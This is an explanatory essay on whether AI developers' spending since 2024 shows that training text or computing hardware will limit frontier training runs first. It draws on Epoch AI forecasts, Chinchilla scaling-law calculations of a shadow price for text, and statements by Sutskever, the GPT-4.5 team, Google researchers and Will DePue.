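# What AI developers' choices since 2024 show about whether training data or hardware runs short first

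## Training data, computing hardware and the forecasts of when each runs short

Large language models are programs that predict text. The companies that build the most capable ones, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, have improved them for years largely by training them on more text with more computing hardware. Both are limited, because people have written only so much text, and chip factories and power companies can expand only so fast. Since 2024 these companies have changed where they put their money and effort, and those choices are evidence about which limit they expect to reach first in the years up to about 2030.

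Developers train a model in two stages. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token, a unit of about three-quarters of an English word, in a very large body of text. It stores what it learns in its parameters, which are numbers that training adjusts. Post-training covers everything after that. Developers train the model on examples of good answers and increasingly use reinforcement learning (RL). In RL, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the behavior that scored well more likely.

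Both stages run on AI chips, which need fast memory beside them, a network between them and a lot of electricity. For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 model with 405 billion parameters, for 72 days on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, an August 2024 study by the nonprofit institute Epoch AI, which tracks the resources behind AI. Including cooling and networking, each chip drew up to 1,700 watts, or 27 megawatts for the whole cluster. The run took about 4×10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), a quantity known as training compute.

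### How much text a run calls for

Two rules of thumb connect compute to text, and Epoch AI uses both. The cost of training depends on the size of the model and the amount of text:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

During training, the chips do about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how the parameter should change. Dividing the total number of operations used to train Llama 3.1 405B by six times its parameter count gives roughly 16 trillion tokens.

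A developer with a fixed amount of compute still has to choose between a large model that reads little and a small one that reads a lot. Hoffmann and colleagues measured this trade-off in 2022 and found the lowest prediction error at around 20 tokens per parameter. A model with that split is compute-optimal. Putting the ratio into the formula gives

training compute ≈ 0.3 × tokens²

so the demand for text grows with the square root of compute. A run of 5×10²⁶ FLOP, about the size of the largest known so far, calls for about 41 trillion tokens and a model of two trillion parameters. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP takes a hundred times the compute but only ten times the text, about 410 trillion tokens.

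Hardware needs, unlike data needs, grow in proportion to the size of a training run, so a run a hundred times larger requires a hundred times the arithmetic. But manufacturers make more and better chips every year, while Epoch AI expected the indexed web to grow by only about 50% by 2030.

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, and it may not hold for sparse models, which use only a fraction of them. *Slowdown After 2028*, a forum essay on the limits to scaling, argues that sparse models do best with far more than 20 tokens per parameter, which would make the text supply run out sooner. A ratio of 80 would double the text demand at any given compute. RL needs little human-written text, so shifting compute to it from pre-training lowers the demand. If half of a 5×10²⁶ FLOP run went to RL, the pre-training half would need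 about 29 trillion tokens instead of 41 trillion.

### The stock of public text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) estimates the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. The estimate excludes text too poor to train on and allows for repetition, because a model can learn from the same text several times.

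Both adjustments rest on findings from 2023. In an earlier paper, from 2022, the Epoch team had counted about 10 trillion tokens of high-quality text, roughly half from the web and half from curated collections such as books and scientific papers, and predicted that developers would use it all by 2024. Penedo and colleagues showed that carefully filtered web text can be better training data than the curated collections, which raised the count about fivefold. Muennighoff and colleagues found that training on the same text several times does little harm, which multiplied the estimate by another two to five. These two results moved the expected date to about 2028, and new findings could easily move it again.

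Villalobos and colleagues estimated when the stock would be fully used by combining two projections of training-set size. One extends the historical growth of datasets, and the other calculates the compute-optimal amount of text from projected compute. Their 80% confidence interval for full use of the stock runs from 2026 to 2032. They wrote that the stock would be enough for a compute-optimal training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, which they expected in 2028. The simple formula gives a lower figure of 2.7×10²⁸ FLOP for 300 trillion tokens.

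That gap is small compared with the uncertainty about the size of the data stock. By the same formula, 100 trillion tokens would support a training run of 3×10²⁷ FLOP, and 1,000 trillion would support one of 3×10²⁹. At the recent growth rate of training compute, four to five times a year, this hundredfold difference amounts to about three years.

Developers also have a commercial reason to train on more text than the compute-optimal rule implies. Each answer uses computing power roughly in proportion to the model's parameters, so a company with many users saves money by training a smaller model on more text. This practice, called overtraining, produces a somewhat worse model for the same training compute, but one that is much cheaper to run. Meta trained Llama 3 70B on ten times as many tokens per parameter as the rule implies. At 5×10²⁶ FLOP, that ratio would raise the text demand from 41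 trillion tokens to about 130 trillion.

Villalobos and colleagues modelled a developer's revenues and costs and found that overtraining by a factor of up to 100 could make sense, depending on how demand responds to better models. The stock of training data would last until 2027 if developers overtrained by a factor of five, but would have run out in 2025 at a factor of 100.

Running out of training text would not stop progress at once. Developers could keep adding parameters while training on the same amount of text. Villalobos and colleagues estimated that this could be worth up to two more orders of magnitude of compute-optimal scaling before the gains level off. The resulting models are expensive to run, so the shortage would first appear as a higher running cost.

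### Power, chips, data and latency up to 2030

The August 2024 study asked whether training compute could go on growing fourfold a year until the end of the decade. Epoch AI concluded that runs of about 2×10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible by 2030, some 4,000 times the largest runs of the time. It worked out separately what each limit would allow:

| Limit | Supply expected by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
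|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 1×10²⁸ to 3×10²⁹ |
| Power, several linked sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2×10²⁸ to 2×10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100 equivalents for training | 1×10²⁹ to 5×10³⁰ (median 9×10²⁹) |
| Data, including images and video | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6×10²⁸ to 2×10³² |
| Latency | Delays on modern chip networks | 3×10³⁰ to 1×10³² |

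Epoch AI based its power estimate on Llama 3.1 405B. A training run of 2×10²⁹ FLOP is 5,000 times larger, but Epoch AI expected it to draw only about 200 times the power, or 6 gigawatts, because chips would become about four times more efficient, lower-precision arithmetic would halve the power needed, and runs would last three times longer. That is still more power than Epoch AI expected one campus to obtain, so developers would have to spread the run over several sites. Gas and solar plants take under two years to build, but transmission lines take about ten, and new power plants in the United States had recently waited five years on average for a grid connection.

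The bottlenecks in chip production in 2024 were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon wafers were not scarce, since the two million H100s projected for 2024 would have taken about 5% of the relevant capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips. Epoch AI projected that chip output would grow 30% to 100% a year, in line with the planned expansion of memory and packaging.

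Latency limits how fast a model can train, though that limit was far from being reached. A model has to finish one batch of text before it starts the next, and each batch takes a minimum time however many chips share the work.

Epoch AI expected power to limit training runs first and chips second, but the order depends heavily on what counts as data. It estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of text, enough for a run of 8×10²⁸ FLOP. That is less than half of the 2×10²⁹ FLOP it thought feasible. By the square-root rule, the larger run would need more than 800 trillion tokens. If only text counts, data would run short before hardware does in the central forecast.

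Images and video close the gap, but their value in text terms is nearly a guess. The study counted one image, or one second of video, as 22 text tokens, within a range of 2 to 290. It was also unclear whether images and video would do much for a model's reasoning. These doubts help explain why the data range spans almost four orders of magnitude.

The study did not count synthetic data, which is text that a model writes for training. But it estimated that generating a full training set with a strong model might take about as much compute as the training itself, doubling the total. If that is right, a developer can respond to a shortage of data by buying more hardware to generate it, so a large chip order is weak evidence that data is plentiful.

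### Revisions since 2024 and the largest known run

Both forecasts date from mid-2024, before developers moved heavily into RL. The main revision is Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, from September 2025. Google DeepMind, which had a stake in the subject, commissioned the report, but the conclusions are Epoch's own. It projected that training runs would use about 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030, half the earlier figure, and draw roughly 10 gigawatts.

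The outlook for text had tightened. Training sets had grown 2.7 times a year, faster than the 2.0 to 2.2 times that compute-optimal training would require at recent rates of compute growth, and Epoch AI thought developers could exhaust public text before 2027. It still did not expect data as a whole to run out by 2030 and called compute "more of a rate-limiting input", partly because models trained with reinforcement learning (RL) can generate more training data. It cited an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-written tokens to train its R1 reasoning model, which generated trillions more from them. It remained uncertain how much such data helps outside mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers.

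The power forecast changed little. Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute later forecast that the largest training runs of 2030 will need 4 to 16 gigawatts. Chip supply has kept growing, with the computing power of newly sold AI chips rising about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings.

Training runs have grown faster than installed computing capacity, which cannot go on indefinitely. *AI in 2030* estimates that a single frontier run in 2025 occupied about 2.5% of the world's installed AI computing power while it lasted. The computing power used per run grows four- to fivefold a year and installed capacity 2.3-fold, so unless runs get longer, that share roughly doubles every year and nears 10% after two years. For comparison, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's research, training and customer service together used 10% to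 15% of world capacity at the end of 2025.

Longer training runs offer only limited relief. They accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and Epoch AI warned that growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer. *Slowdown After 2028* gives a more pessimistic forecast, in which compute grows three to four times more slowly after 2027–2029 and natural text runs out at around the same time.

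The largest known training run provides a rough check on these projections. As of September 2026, Epoch AI listed this as xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, and estimated that training compute for frontier language models had grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that pace held from Grok 4's release in July 2025, runs would reach 5×10²⁸ FLOP in mid-2028, the year Villalobos and colleagues expected runs of that size.

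But Grok 4 still held the record for training compute more than a year after its release, when at fivefold annual growth a larger run would have been expected. Developers may have done larger training runs that outsiders have not been able to measure. When developers do not publish their training compute, Epoch estimates it from the hardware, the cost or the model's test scores, according to Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models*. Developers may also have seen less reason to do larger runs. Grok 4 learned from more pre-training data than any model before it, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

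AI developers know their own training sets and chip orders, which outside forecasters have to guess at. The choices developers have made about data and hardware for more than two years may therefore indicate which limit they expect to reach first. In 2024 Villalobos and colleagues observed that the leading laboratories spent far more on compute than on data, and said they would expect this to reverse if data became the bottleneck. Spending totals are a crude guide, however, because what a company pays for an input can differ from what one more unit would be worth to it (the input's shadow price).

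## How spending decisions can reveal a shortage

Economists often infer what people want from what they buy. Paul Samuelson proposed the method, called revealed preference, in 1938. If a shopper can afford either of two baskets of goods and takes the first, the shopper prefers that one, whatever he or she says. The observer has to know the prices, the budget and the rejected basket.

An AI developer wants the best model it can get for its money, so its purchases show how much it expects text and chips to improve the model. Outsiders usually see only part of what a developer bought, sometimes see the price, and almost never see the offers it refused.

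### The equal-gain rule

A company that makes the most of its budget gets the same gain from the last dollar it spends on each input. If another $1 million of text would lower a model's prediction error twice as much as another $1 million of computing, the developer should move money from computing to text. Each further batch of text helps less than the one before, and the developer should stop when the two gains are equal:

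error reduction per extra token ÷ price per token = error reduction per extra FLOP ÷ price per FLOP

*Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) derives this condition for a developer that chooses the model's size, the amount of distinct text and how many times to train on that text.

The rule applies only to the last dollar spent and doesn't determine the totals, so a developer can spend more on data while getting less of it. Bryant and Liu illustrate this with a fixed budget. At a price they associate with web text, the best plan spends 12% of the budget on data and buys 120 billion tokens. At a thousand times that price, which they associate with expert-made data, the best plan spends 86% and buys fewer than 1 billion tokens. They chose some of the constants for illustration, so the percentages are not forecasts.

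The bill rises in this example because a large model cannot easily make up for missing text. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a buyer shifts the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) calculates an elasticity of about 0.76 between model size and text. So if text gets 1% more expensive relative to model size, the developer uses only about 0.76% less text per parameter, and text takes a larger share of spending.

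A developer can also spend more on data at constant prices, because text becomes more valuable to it as it adds chips. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) treats computing and data as complements, meaning that with a fixed amount of text, more computing reduces the error only to a floor. A developer that doubles its chips will therefore want more text even when text is plentiful. The extra spending may also be for a new use that doesn't help pre-training, such as a license to show current news in a chatbot's answers.

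However, a developer may also spend little on an input that is severely short. The equal-gain rule assumes that the developer can buy more of each input at the going price. Public web text costs little beyond the work of collecting it, but the amount is limited. A developer that has used all of it may badly want another trillion tokens and find nobody who can sell them, so its spending on text stays low while the shadow price of text rises.

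### A shadow price for text

The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022, known as the Chinchilla scaling law after the model they trained, gives a rough estimate of that shadow price:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's prediction error, or loss; N is the number of parameters; and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even with a model of unlimited size and unlimited text, because language is partly unpredictable. The other two terms are the errors due to limited model size and limited text. Their sum is the reducible loss, which a developer can lower.

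Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the constants from over 400 training runs. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of those runs from a published chart and found that the constants fitted them poorly. The fitting program had stopped too early, and the paper had rounded the results too much. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter for a model like Chinchilla, although Hoffmann's team had trained it on 20 and two of their other methods supported that ratio. The corrected constants agree with 20:

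L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP, the size that Villalobos and colleagues expected in 2028, would need 408 trillion tokens. If the developer can find only 100 trillion, the low end of their estimate of the stock of training data, it can still use all its computing power by training a model four times as large.

| | Enough text | Text capped |
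|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 408 trillion | 100 trillion |
| Parameters | 20 trillion | 83 trillion |
| Error due to limited model size | 0.01132 | 0.00694 |
| Error due to limited text | 0.00943 | 0.01578 |
| Reducible loss | 0.02075 | 0.02272 |

The cap raises the reducible loss by about 9.5%, the same increase a developer with enough text would see from using 40% less compute. The equivalent cut in compute is this large because compute reduces the loss slowly. With the best split of compute between model size and training text, the reducible loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.178, so ten times the compute removes only about a third of it.

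If the run costs $10 billion and the cost is proportional to compute, a developer with enough text could match the capped model for $6 billion. Lifting the cap is then worth $4 billion, or an average of about $13 per million tokens for the 308 trillion missing tokens. At that price, a 75,000-word book, which is about 100,000 tokens, would be worth about $1.30.

The value of additional tokens falls steeply, from about $49 per million just beyond the cap to zero at 339 trillion tokens, the exact optimum for these constants at this scale. The average over that range is about $17 per million.

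The value also depends on what the developer holds fixed. The $4 billion is what it could give up from a $10 billion budget and still end up with an equally good model. To reach the uncapped quality with only 100 trillion tokens, it would have to train a still larger model, using about 2.6 times the compute. That would cost an extra $16 billion, or $52 for every million missing tokens. A company in a close race may value text this way, and would then pay four times as much for it.

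### Weak points of the estimate

The largest training runs used to fit the constants had about 16 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. A run of 5×10²⁸ FLOP uses about a million times as much compute, and small errors in the exponents grow over that range. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, tested how much this matters on four published sets of training runs, including the one that Besiroglu and colleagues reconstructed. They looked for other constants that fitted each set at least as well as those from the standard method, then extended the curves to 300 times the largest compute in the data. The most extreme curves differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss.

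Part of that spread comes from the standard method, which does not always find the best fit. But on artificial data, Mlodozeniec and Frei found two fits that were both within 1% of the best possible and differed 75-fold. The dollar figures for text are therefore order-of-magnitude estimates at best.

Hoffmann's original constants also show how uncertain these estimates are. They imply an optimum of about 1,150 trillion tokens at this scale, so the same cap would be equivalent to losing about 81% of the compute, or $8 billion. The ratio of text to parameters is better established than the dollar values. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) retested the original analysis with several changes and confirmed its advice on how to split compute.

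The formula may also be wrong to simply add the error from limited text to the error from limited model size, which assumes that a text shortage hurts small and large models equally. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes on fixed amounts of text and found that a shortage hurt the larger models more. The capped run has the larger model, so the formula may understate how much the shortage hurts it. However, the study used at most 1.4 billion parameters and 400 million tokens, far less than a frontier run.

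*How Much Is a Dataset Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula counts tokens regardless of their content. It therefore gives a page of a physics textbook the same value as a page of advertising. The $13 is an average for text about as useful as the rest of the training set, and a seller of rarer text could reasonably ask for more.

Two business considerations raise the value of text. First, a developer can reuse text to train its next model, but it can't reuse the computing from a training run. If the license allows reuse and the text is worth as much each time, three runs would justify paying $39 per million tokens. Second, the capped model would cost about four times as much per answer to serve to customers. A developer with many users would probably train a smaller model and accept a higher error, so the cap would cost it more than $4 billion.

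### What each hypothesis predicts

Three accounts of the developers' behavior are in play. They may expect data to run short first, or they may expect hardware to. Or neither is short yet, and other uses of the same money, mainly RL, simply improve models more. Each account predicts a different pattern:

| | Data runs short first | Hardware runs short first | Better returns elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
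| Text bought | More, even as the price rises | Little beyond what is cheap, since chips to train on it are lacking | Little more general text; money goes to tasks for RL |
| Idle chips | Spare capacity in pre-training, which moves to other work | None; projects wait for chips | None; chips move from pre-training to RL |
| Size of pre-training runs | Stops growing, or grows only through larger models | Grows as fast as new chips arrive | Stops growing although text and chips are available |
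| Data-efficiency research | Much, including methods that use extra computing to save text | Little; research aims to save computing | Little; research aims at better RL |
| Prices | Text gets dearer and chip rents ease | Chip rents rise and text stays cheap | Expert-made tasks get dearer and text stays cheap |

A stall in the size of pre-training runs, such as the period of over a year when xAI's Grok 4 held the record, is equally consistent with a data shortage and with better returns on spending elsewhere. Idle chips would be good evidence of a data shortage, but developers can nearly always find another use for spare chips, such as serving customers.

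Data-efficiency research is stronger evidence because the methods can require extra computing. Xu and colleagues tested a method that trains a model on each text twice, once as written and once with some of the words hidden. It improved their models about as much as 30% more distinct text would have. A developer short of text might find the second pass worthwhile, but one short of hardware would have little reason to run it. If the leading developers used such methods in their largest training runs, that would be good evidence that they lack text.

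How developers respond to cheaper computing is another test of whether data or hardware is the limit. In Hao and Merrill's model of a profit-seeking developer, a company limited by hardware spends more on training when computing gets cheaper, because a larger model would now earn back its cost. A company limited by data has a fixed amount of text to train on and no use for a much larger model, so it does the same training for less money. Hao and Merrill conclude that if data were the limit, a profit-maximizing company would not have increased its training compute as much as developers recently have.

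This counts against the view that data already limited training runs in recent years. But the model assumes that the company has no competitors and that text is free. The growth rate also describes a trend that began in 2020, so it is weak evidence of what developers have expected since the largest known run stopped growing.

### Obstacles to inference

Developers can use extra compute to make up for some missing text, so a company that orders many chips may still be short of text. If generating text takes about as much compute as training on it, as Epoch AI roughly estimated, generating the 308 trillion missing tokens would cost about $7.5 billion. If generated text were as good as human text, that would be much cheaper than spending $16 billion on a larger model.

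It is hard to estimate from company records how far text and computing can replace each other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) used data on AI companies to make a similar estimate for computing and research staff. One version of its model gave an elasticity of 2.58, which means that computing can easily replace staff. Another version, which measured computing against the size of frontier experiments, gave −0.10, statistically no different from zero, which means that computing cannot replace staff at all. An estimate for text and computing could also change this much with the version of the model used.

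Hardware and training data also have different lead times. Developers commit to chips, buildings and power years ahead, but can often buy text within months. The chips that arrive this year therefore reflect what a developer expected when it ordered them, and it will use the chips it has paid for even if its expectations have changed. A small data bill today is weak evidence about whether data will be short in 2030, because the developer can wait to buy text until a training run needs it. It has a reason to buy early only if a rival might secure exclusive rights first.

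Developers use most of their chips to serve customers and run experiments rather than for their largest training runs. A developer that expected no further gains from pre-training might still order more chips every year to meet customer demand. Total capital spending is therefore weak evidence about training unless the developer reports how it divides its chips.

AI developers copy one another, so similar decisions by several companies may reflect only one company's judgment about a shortage. If one company signs a deal with a publisher and four others follow, only the first may have studied whether text is scarce. The others may be protecting themselves against a lawsuit or making sure that no competitor gets exclusive access to the archive. Similarly, a company may match its rivals' chip orders to avoid losing its place in the queue. Different choices by companies with similar resources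 would reveal more about what each expects.

Developers' statements about their own limits are even weaker evidence, because developers risk little by making them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2025 that he saw no reason for exponentially growing investment in AI to stop soon. Hao and Merrill note that he has "a clear agenda", and that his claim holds in their model only if efficiency keeps improving and data does not become a constraint. Companies have a motive to call hardware the bottleneck when they are raising money for data centers, and to play down their need for text when they are negotiating with publishers. A statement is stronger evidence when it goes against the company's interest, or when the company backs it with money it cannot get back.

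## The view that developers are already short of data

Since late 2024, several people who have trained the largest models, or run companies that do, have warned of a shortage of data. Commentators often quote them together, but the speakers make three different claims:

- Public text is finite.
- Text already limits some frontier training runs.
- Data will run short before hardware does in the runs of about 2030.

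Almost everyone agrees that public text is finite, but that alone does not establish when a shortage will occur. Text can also limit a training run long before the whole stock is used, for example if a developer has used all the good text in one field. The claim about 2030 is the hardest to support because it compares two rates of growth, so it requires accurate forecasts for chips and power as well as text.

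### Sutskever and Musk on peak data

Ilya Sutskever made the best-known statement of this view in December 2024 at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. He said that pre-training "will unquestionably end" because computing power keeps growing while "we have but one internet". In the same passage, from CEOInterviews' *Ilya Sutskever on AI pre-training*, he called data the fossil fuel of AI and said that "we've hit peak data".

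The comparison with fossil fuel is loose, since training a model on a text does not use the text up. The Decoder, an AI news site, noted that people can copy data files and suggested that Sutskever meant the knowledge a model can extract from them. On that reading, a developer that has trained on the whole web can reuse it to train its next model, but there is no larger web that would make that model better.

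Sutskever's argument depends only on demand for text growing faster than the web, which Epoch AI's forecasts also show. Demand will therefore exceed supply eventually, but the date depends on how much of the available text developers have already used, and Sutskever gave no figure for that.

He was in a good position to know OpenAI's plans because he co-founded the company and was its chief scientist until May 2024, about a year after work on GPT-4.5 began. By the time of the talk, however, he was running a new company, Safe Superintelligence, which has raised $3 billion, according to the forum post *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*. A laboratory that cannot outspend Google benefits if investors and researchers believe that new ideas now matter more than larger clusters. He gave up nothing by expressing this belief in a talk. Founding a company on it was a bigger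 commitment, although a small laboratory would probably have had to rely on new ideas anyway.

In January 2025, Elon Musk went further, saying in a conversation streamed on X that in the previous year AI companies had used up essentially all human knowledge for training, and that synthetic data was the way to add more. Musk owned xAI, so he could have known how much text it had left, but he also owned X, whose archive of posts becomes more valuable if public text is scarce. Yet that July xAI released Grok 4, with its record amount of pre-training data. Either xAI had found more data, or synthetic and repeated text made up the difference.

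### The GPT-4.5 conversation

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Sam Altman called it "a giant, expensive model", according to Axios' *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 could be the last of its kind* (2025), and OpenAI described it as its last model that did not reason step by step before answering. In April the company published a conversation between Altman and three people who had worked on the model: Alex Paino, who led the machine-learning side of pre-training; Amin Tootoonchian, the chief system architect; and Daniel Selsam, who worked on data efficiency and algorithms.

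Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, published excerpts from the conversation. In them, one speaker said that OpenAI had been largely compute-constrained through GPT-4, so its research had gone into that problem, but that starting with GPT-4.5 the company was "much more data bound" for "some aspects of the data". Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of machine-made notes on the conversation, records a broader remark: "We're no longer compute constrained on the best models we can produce."

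These remarks are stronger evidence than a conference keynote because the speakers were describing a training run they had just completed. The run had taken hundreds of people about two years to prepare and carry out. They had done large trial runs and studied how each change behaved at increasing scale, so they had evidence about how much more text or more computing would have helped. The first speaker also limited the claim to part of the data, which makes it less likely to be a slogan.

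The remarks also ran against OpenAI's commercial interest, since it was raising money for Stargate, its data-center program. But they could help OpenAI attract researchers who wanted to work on data efficiency. A shortage of data was also a respectable explanation for a model that, in Lockwood's view, did not justify its running costs. And the speakers were not committing money on the basis of what they said.

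GPT-4.5 had probably not exhausted all public text. OpenAI has not published the size of the training run, but if it was no larger than Grok 4's, the largest known, it needed at most about 41 trillion tokens, or 82 trillion for a sparse model trained on 80 tokens per parameter. Both figures are below the low end of Villalobos and colleagues' estimate of the usable stock, which is 100 trillion. The shortage was more likely of particular kinds of text. Books, scientific papers and the best web pages are a small part of the total, and a developer can run out of them while plenty of poorer text remains.

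Another detail from the conversation suggests that OpenAI had already used much of the web. Developers test a pre-trained model by measuring how well it predicts text it has not seen. One speaker said these tests become unreliable if a company can train on the entire internet, because the model may have memorized the test. OpenAI's best test text was its own internal code, which it knew was not online. But leaked copies of a single test can also spoil a measurement, so this is only a hint about how much public text was left.

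Earlier statements from OpenAI suggest that the shortage was mild. The launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-4.5*, attributed the model to more compute and more data, so the company had found additional text. When the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked why the model was not called GPT-5, OpenAI's Mark Chen replied that its performance matched the company's scaling predictions for a GPT-4.5. In OpenAI's naming, a whole number stood for a hundredfold increase in compute and half a number for about a tenfold one, which calls for roughly three times as much text.

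The two accounts are compatible, because a moderate shortage of text does little damage at this scale. Suppose a developer doing a run the size of Grok 4's finds only half the compute-optimal amount of text and doubles the size of the model instead. The corrected Chinchilla constants give:

| | 41 trillion tokens | 20 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2 trillion | 4 trillion |
| Error due to limited model size | 0.0252 | 0.0198 |
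| Error due to limited text | 0.0219 | 0.0282 |
| Reducible loss | 0.0471 | 0.0480 |

The reducible loss rises by only about 2%, the same as if the developer lost 10% of its compute. OpenAI could have had only half the text it wanted and still got a result close to its prediction. The doubled running cost would be the larger penalty.

GPT-4.5 was expensive to run. Lockwood lists OpenAI's price as $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, against $5 and $15 for GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model. The price fits Villalobos and colleagues' expectation that a text shortage would show up first as a higher running cost, but it could have other causes. A model trained with ten times the compute would be large even if its developer had all the text it could use, and prices also depend on profit margins and on how many chips a company has available to serve customers.

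The same run also needed more computing than any one of OpenAI's clusters could supply, so OpenAI had to divide the training between several clusters and change the software that synchronized them. Tootoonchian said that another tenfold increase would require a system that could keep working when parts of it failed. Computing was therefore a practical obstacle to building the model, even if better use of data offered the larger gain once the model existed.

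OpenAI may have stopped making models like GPT-4.5 for a reason other than a data shortage. Axios reported that Bob McGrew, a former head of research at the company, said pre-training was not the best use of compute. A developer that agreed with him would have avoided larger pre-training runs even with unlimited text.

### Gemini 3 and the disagreement among insiders

By November 2025 Sutskever had become more cautious about timing. A year earlier he had said that data had already peaked, but in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, published as *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that pre-training would run out of data "at some point". He still called the data "very clearly finite", but acknowledged that Google seemed to have found a way to get more out of pre-training with its Gemini models.

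He based that remark on what people were saying on Twitter, and cited the same source for the claim that developers now used more compute for RL than for pre-training. This suggests he no longer had inside knowledge of the largest runs, so the interview is weaker evidence about them than a statement from someone who works on them.

Sutskever separately argued in the interview that models generalize much worse than people, and he doubted for this reason that a hundredfold increase in scale would transform what they can do. A teenager has read a tiny fraction of the text in a training set, yet avoids mistakes that models make. If Sutskever is right, the problem lies in how models learn, and doubling the supply of text would not solve it either. A developer with plenty of text could reach the same conclusion.

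In a December 2025 interview, Sebastian Borgeaud, a pre-training lead for Gemini 3, described a shift from effectively unlimited data to a data-limited regime. Like the GPT-4.5 team, he had direct knowledge of a frontier run, and Google gained little by admitting to a limit just after releasing the model. But a data-limited regime means that the amount of data now shapes how researchers design a run, not that the data has run out. His remark also does not show whether chips or power will be scarcer than data in 2030.

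Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, rejected the idea that pre-training data was running out. According to notes taken by an attendee, gdymind, he told an audience after the release of Gemini 3, "I don't quite buy it." The notes also have him saying that Gemini had trained on only a portion of the available video. His exact words are uncertain because these are notes, not a recording.

Dean and Borgeaud may both be right. Dean's evidence was about video, and a company can run short of good text while much of its video goes unused. Google also has far more video than most of its competitors because it owns YouTube. Dean's remark shows that Google had more data to try, but not how much that data would improve a model's reasoning or writing.

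Another of Dean's answers is stronger evidence against the view that text was already short. Asked about healthcare material and support for many languages, he called pre-training something like a zero-sum game between types of data. A developer short of text could include everything worth training on. If more of one type means less of another, something else is scarce, either the compute to process more tokens or the parameters to store what the model learns. Dean suggested adding separate modules for languages, which points to limited capacity in the model.

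He also warned that text written by weaker models is spreading across the web and can harm training, so Google puts a lot of effort into filtering. That supports the pessimists, because the stock of useful text then grows more slowly than the web.

Two other chief executives had played down the problem before Sutskever's talk. In November 2024 Sam Altman wrote on X that "there is no wall". The same month, Dario Amodei of Anthropic told Lex Fridman that data might run out, but he expected synthetic data and reasoning methods to offer ways around it. Both men led companies that depended on investors' belief in further scaling, so their optimism is weak evidence. Amodei also accepted that natural text is limited and disputed only that this would stop progress. Altman's denial fits poorly with the conversation OpenAI published five months later, although a team can be limited by data in some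 respects and still make progress.

### DePue and the missing knowledge of the economy

*A Stargate for Data*, a July 2026 essay by Will DePue, makes the broadest case for a shortage. DePue, who has worked at OpenAI, argues that the internet was a one-time subsidy to AI. People spent decades writing and digitizing text for other purposes, and developers got it almost free. Computing has kept growing since then, while developers are "entering a data-limited regime". He estimates the useful public stock at about 300 trillion tokens. That is also Villalobos and colleagues' central estimate, so it is probably not an independent count.

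DePue thinks that RL only postponed the data shortage. It let developers use mathematics and programming tasks whose answers a computer can check, which pre-training had not fully exploited. Many of those tasks were freely available online, but he thinks developers are now running out of hard ones. If he is right, a developer that moves compute from pre-training to RL will run short of data there too.

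However, DePue is concerned more with what the available text covers than with how much of it there is. He argues that models do well at software engineering because programmers have put so much code and discussion online. They do worse at accounting, medicine and law because much of the relevant knowledge is in private files or in people's heads. He thinks models would be as good at those subjects if developers had equally complete data, and that the speed of automation will depend on how fast developers can collect it. He expects them to spend more than $100 billion a year on data by 2030.

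DePue expects the value of an additional dataset to rise as models improve, unlike that of additional general text, which falls. The reason is that a company can't automate a job until the last gaps in the model's ability to do it are closed. This helps explain why the price of data could rise even if general text stayed plentiful. If a job takes 100 steps and a single error spoils the result, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes the job 37% of the time. At 99.9% it succeeds about 90% of the time, so a dataset that removes a few rare errors can be worth more than a large earlier one.

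But a shortage of this kind does not limit the size of training runs. A developer could have enough text for a run of 10²⁹ FLOP and still produce a model that knows little about how an insurance company handles a disputed claim. DePue's "binding constraint" is what keeps present models from automating the economy. He mostly assumes that computing will keep growing as it has, and does not examine whether the power and chip limits that worried Epoch AI would restrict the largest runs before data does.

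He is also more confident in the comparison between fields than the evidence he gives supports. Programming differs from law and medicine in how quickly results can be checked, as well as in the amount of public data. A computer can run and test code within seconds, whereas the outcome of a treatment or a contract dispute may take years to emerge. That difference could explain some of the gap in models' performance between these fields, and more documents would not close that part of the gap.

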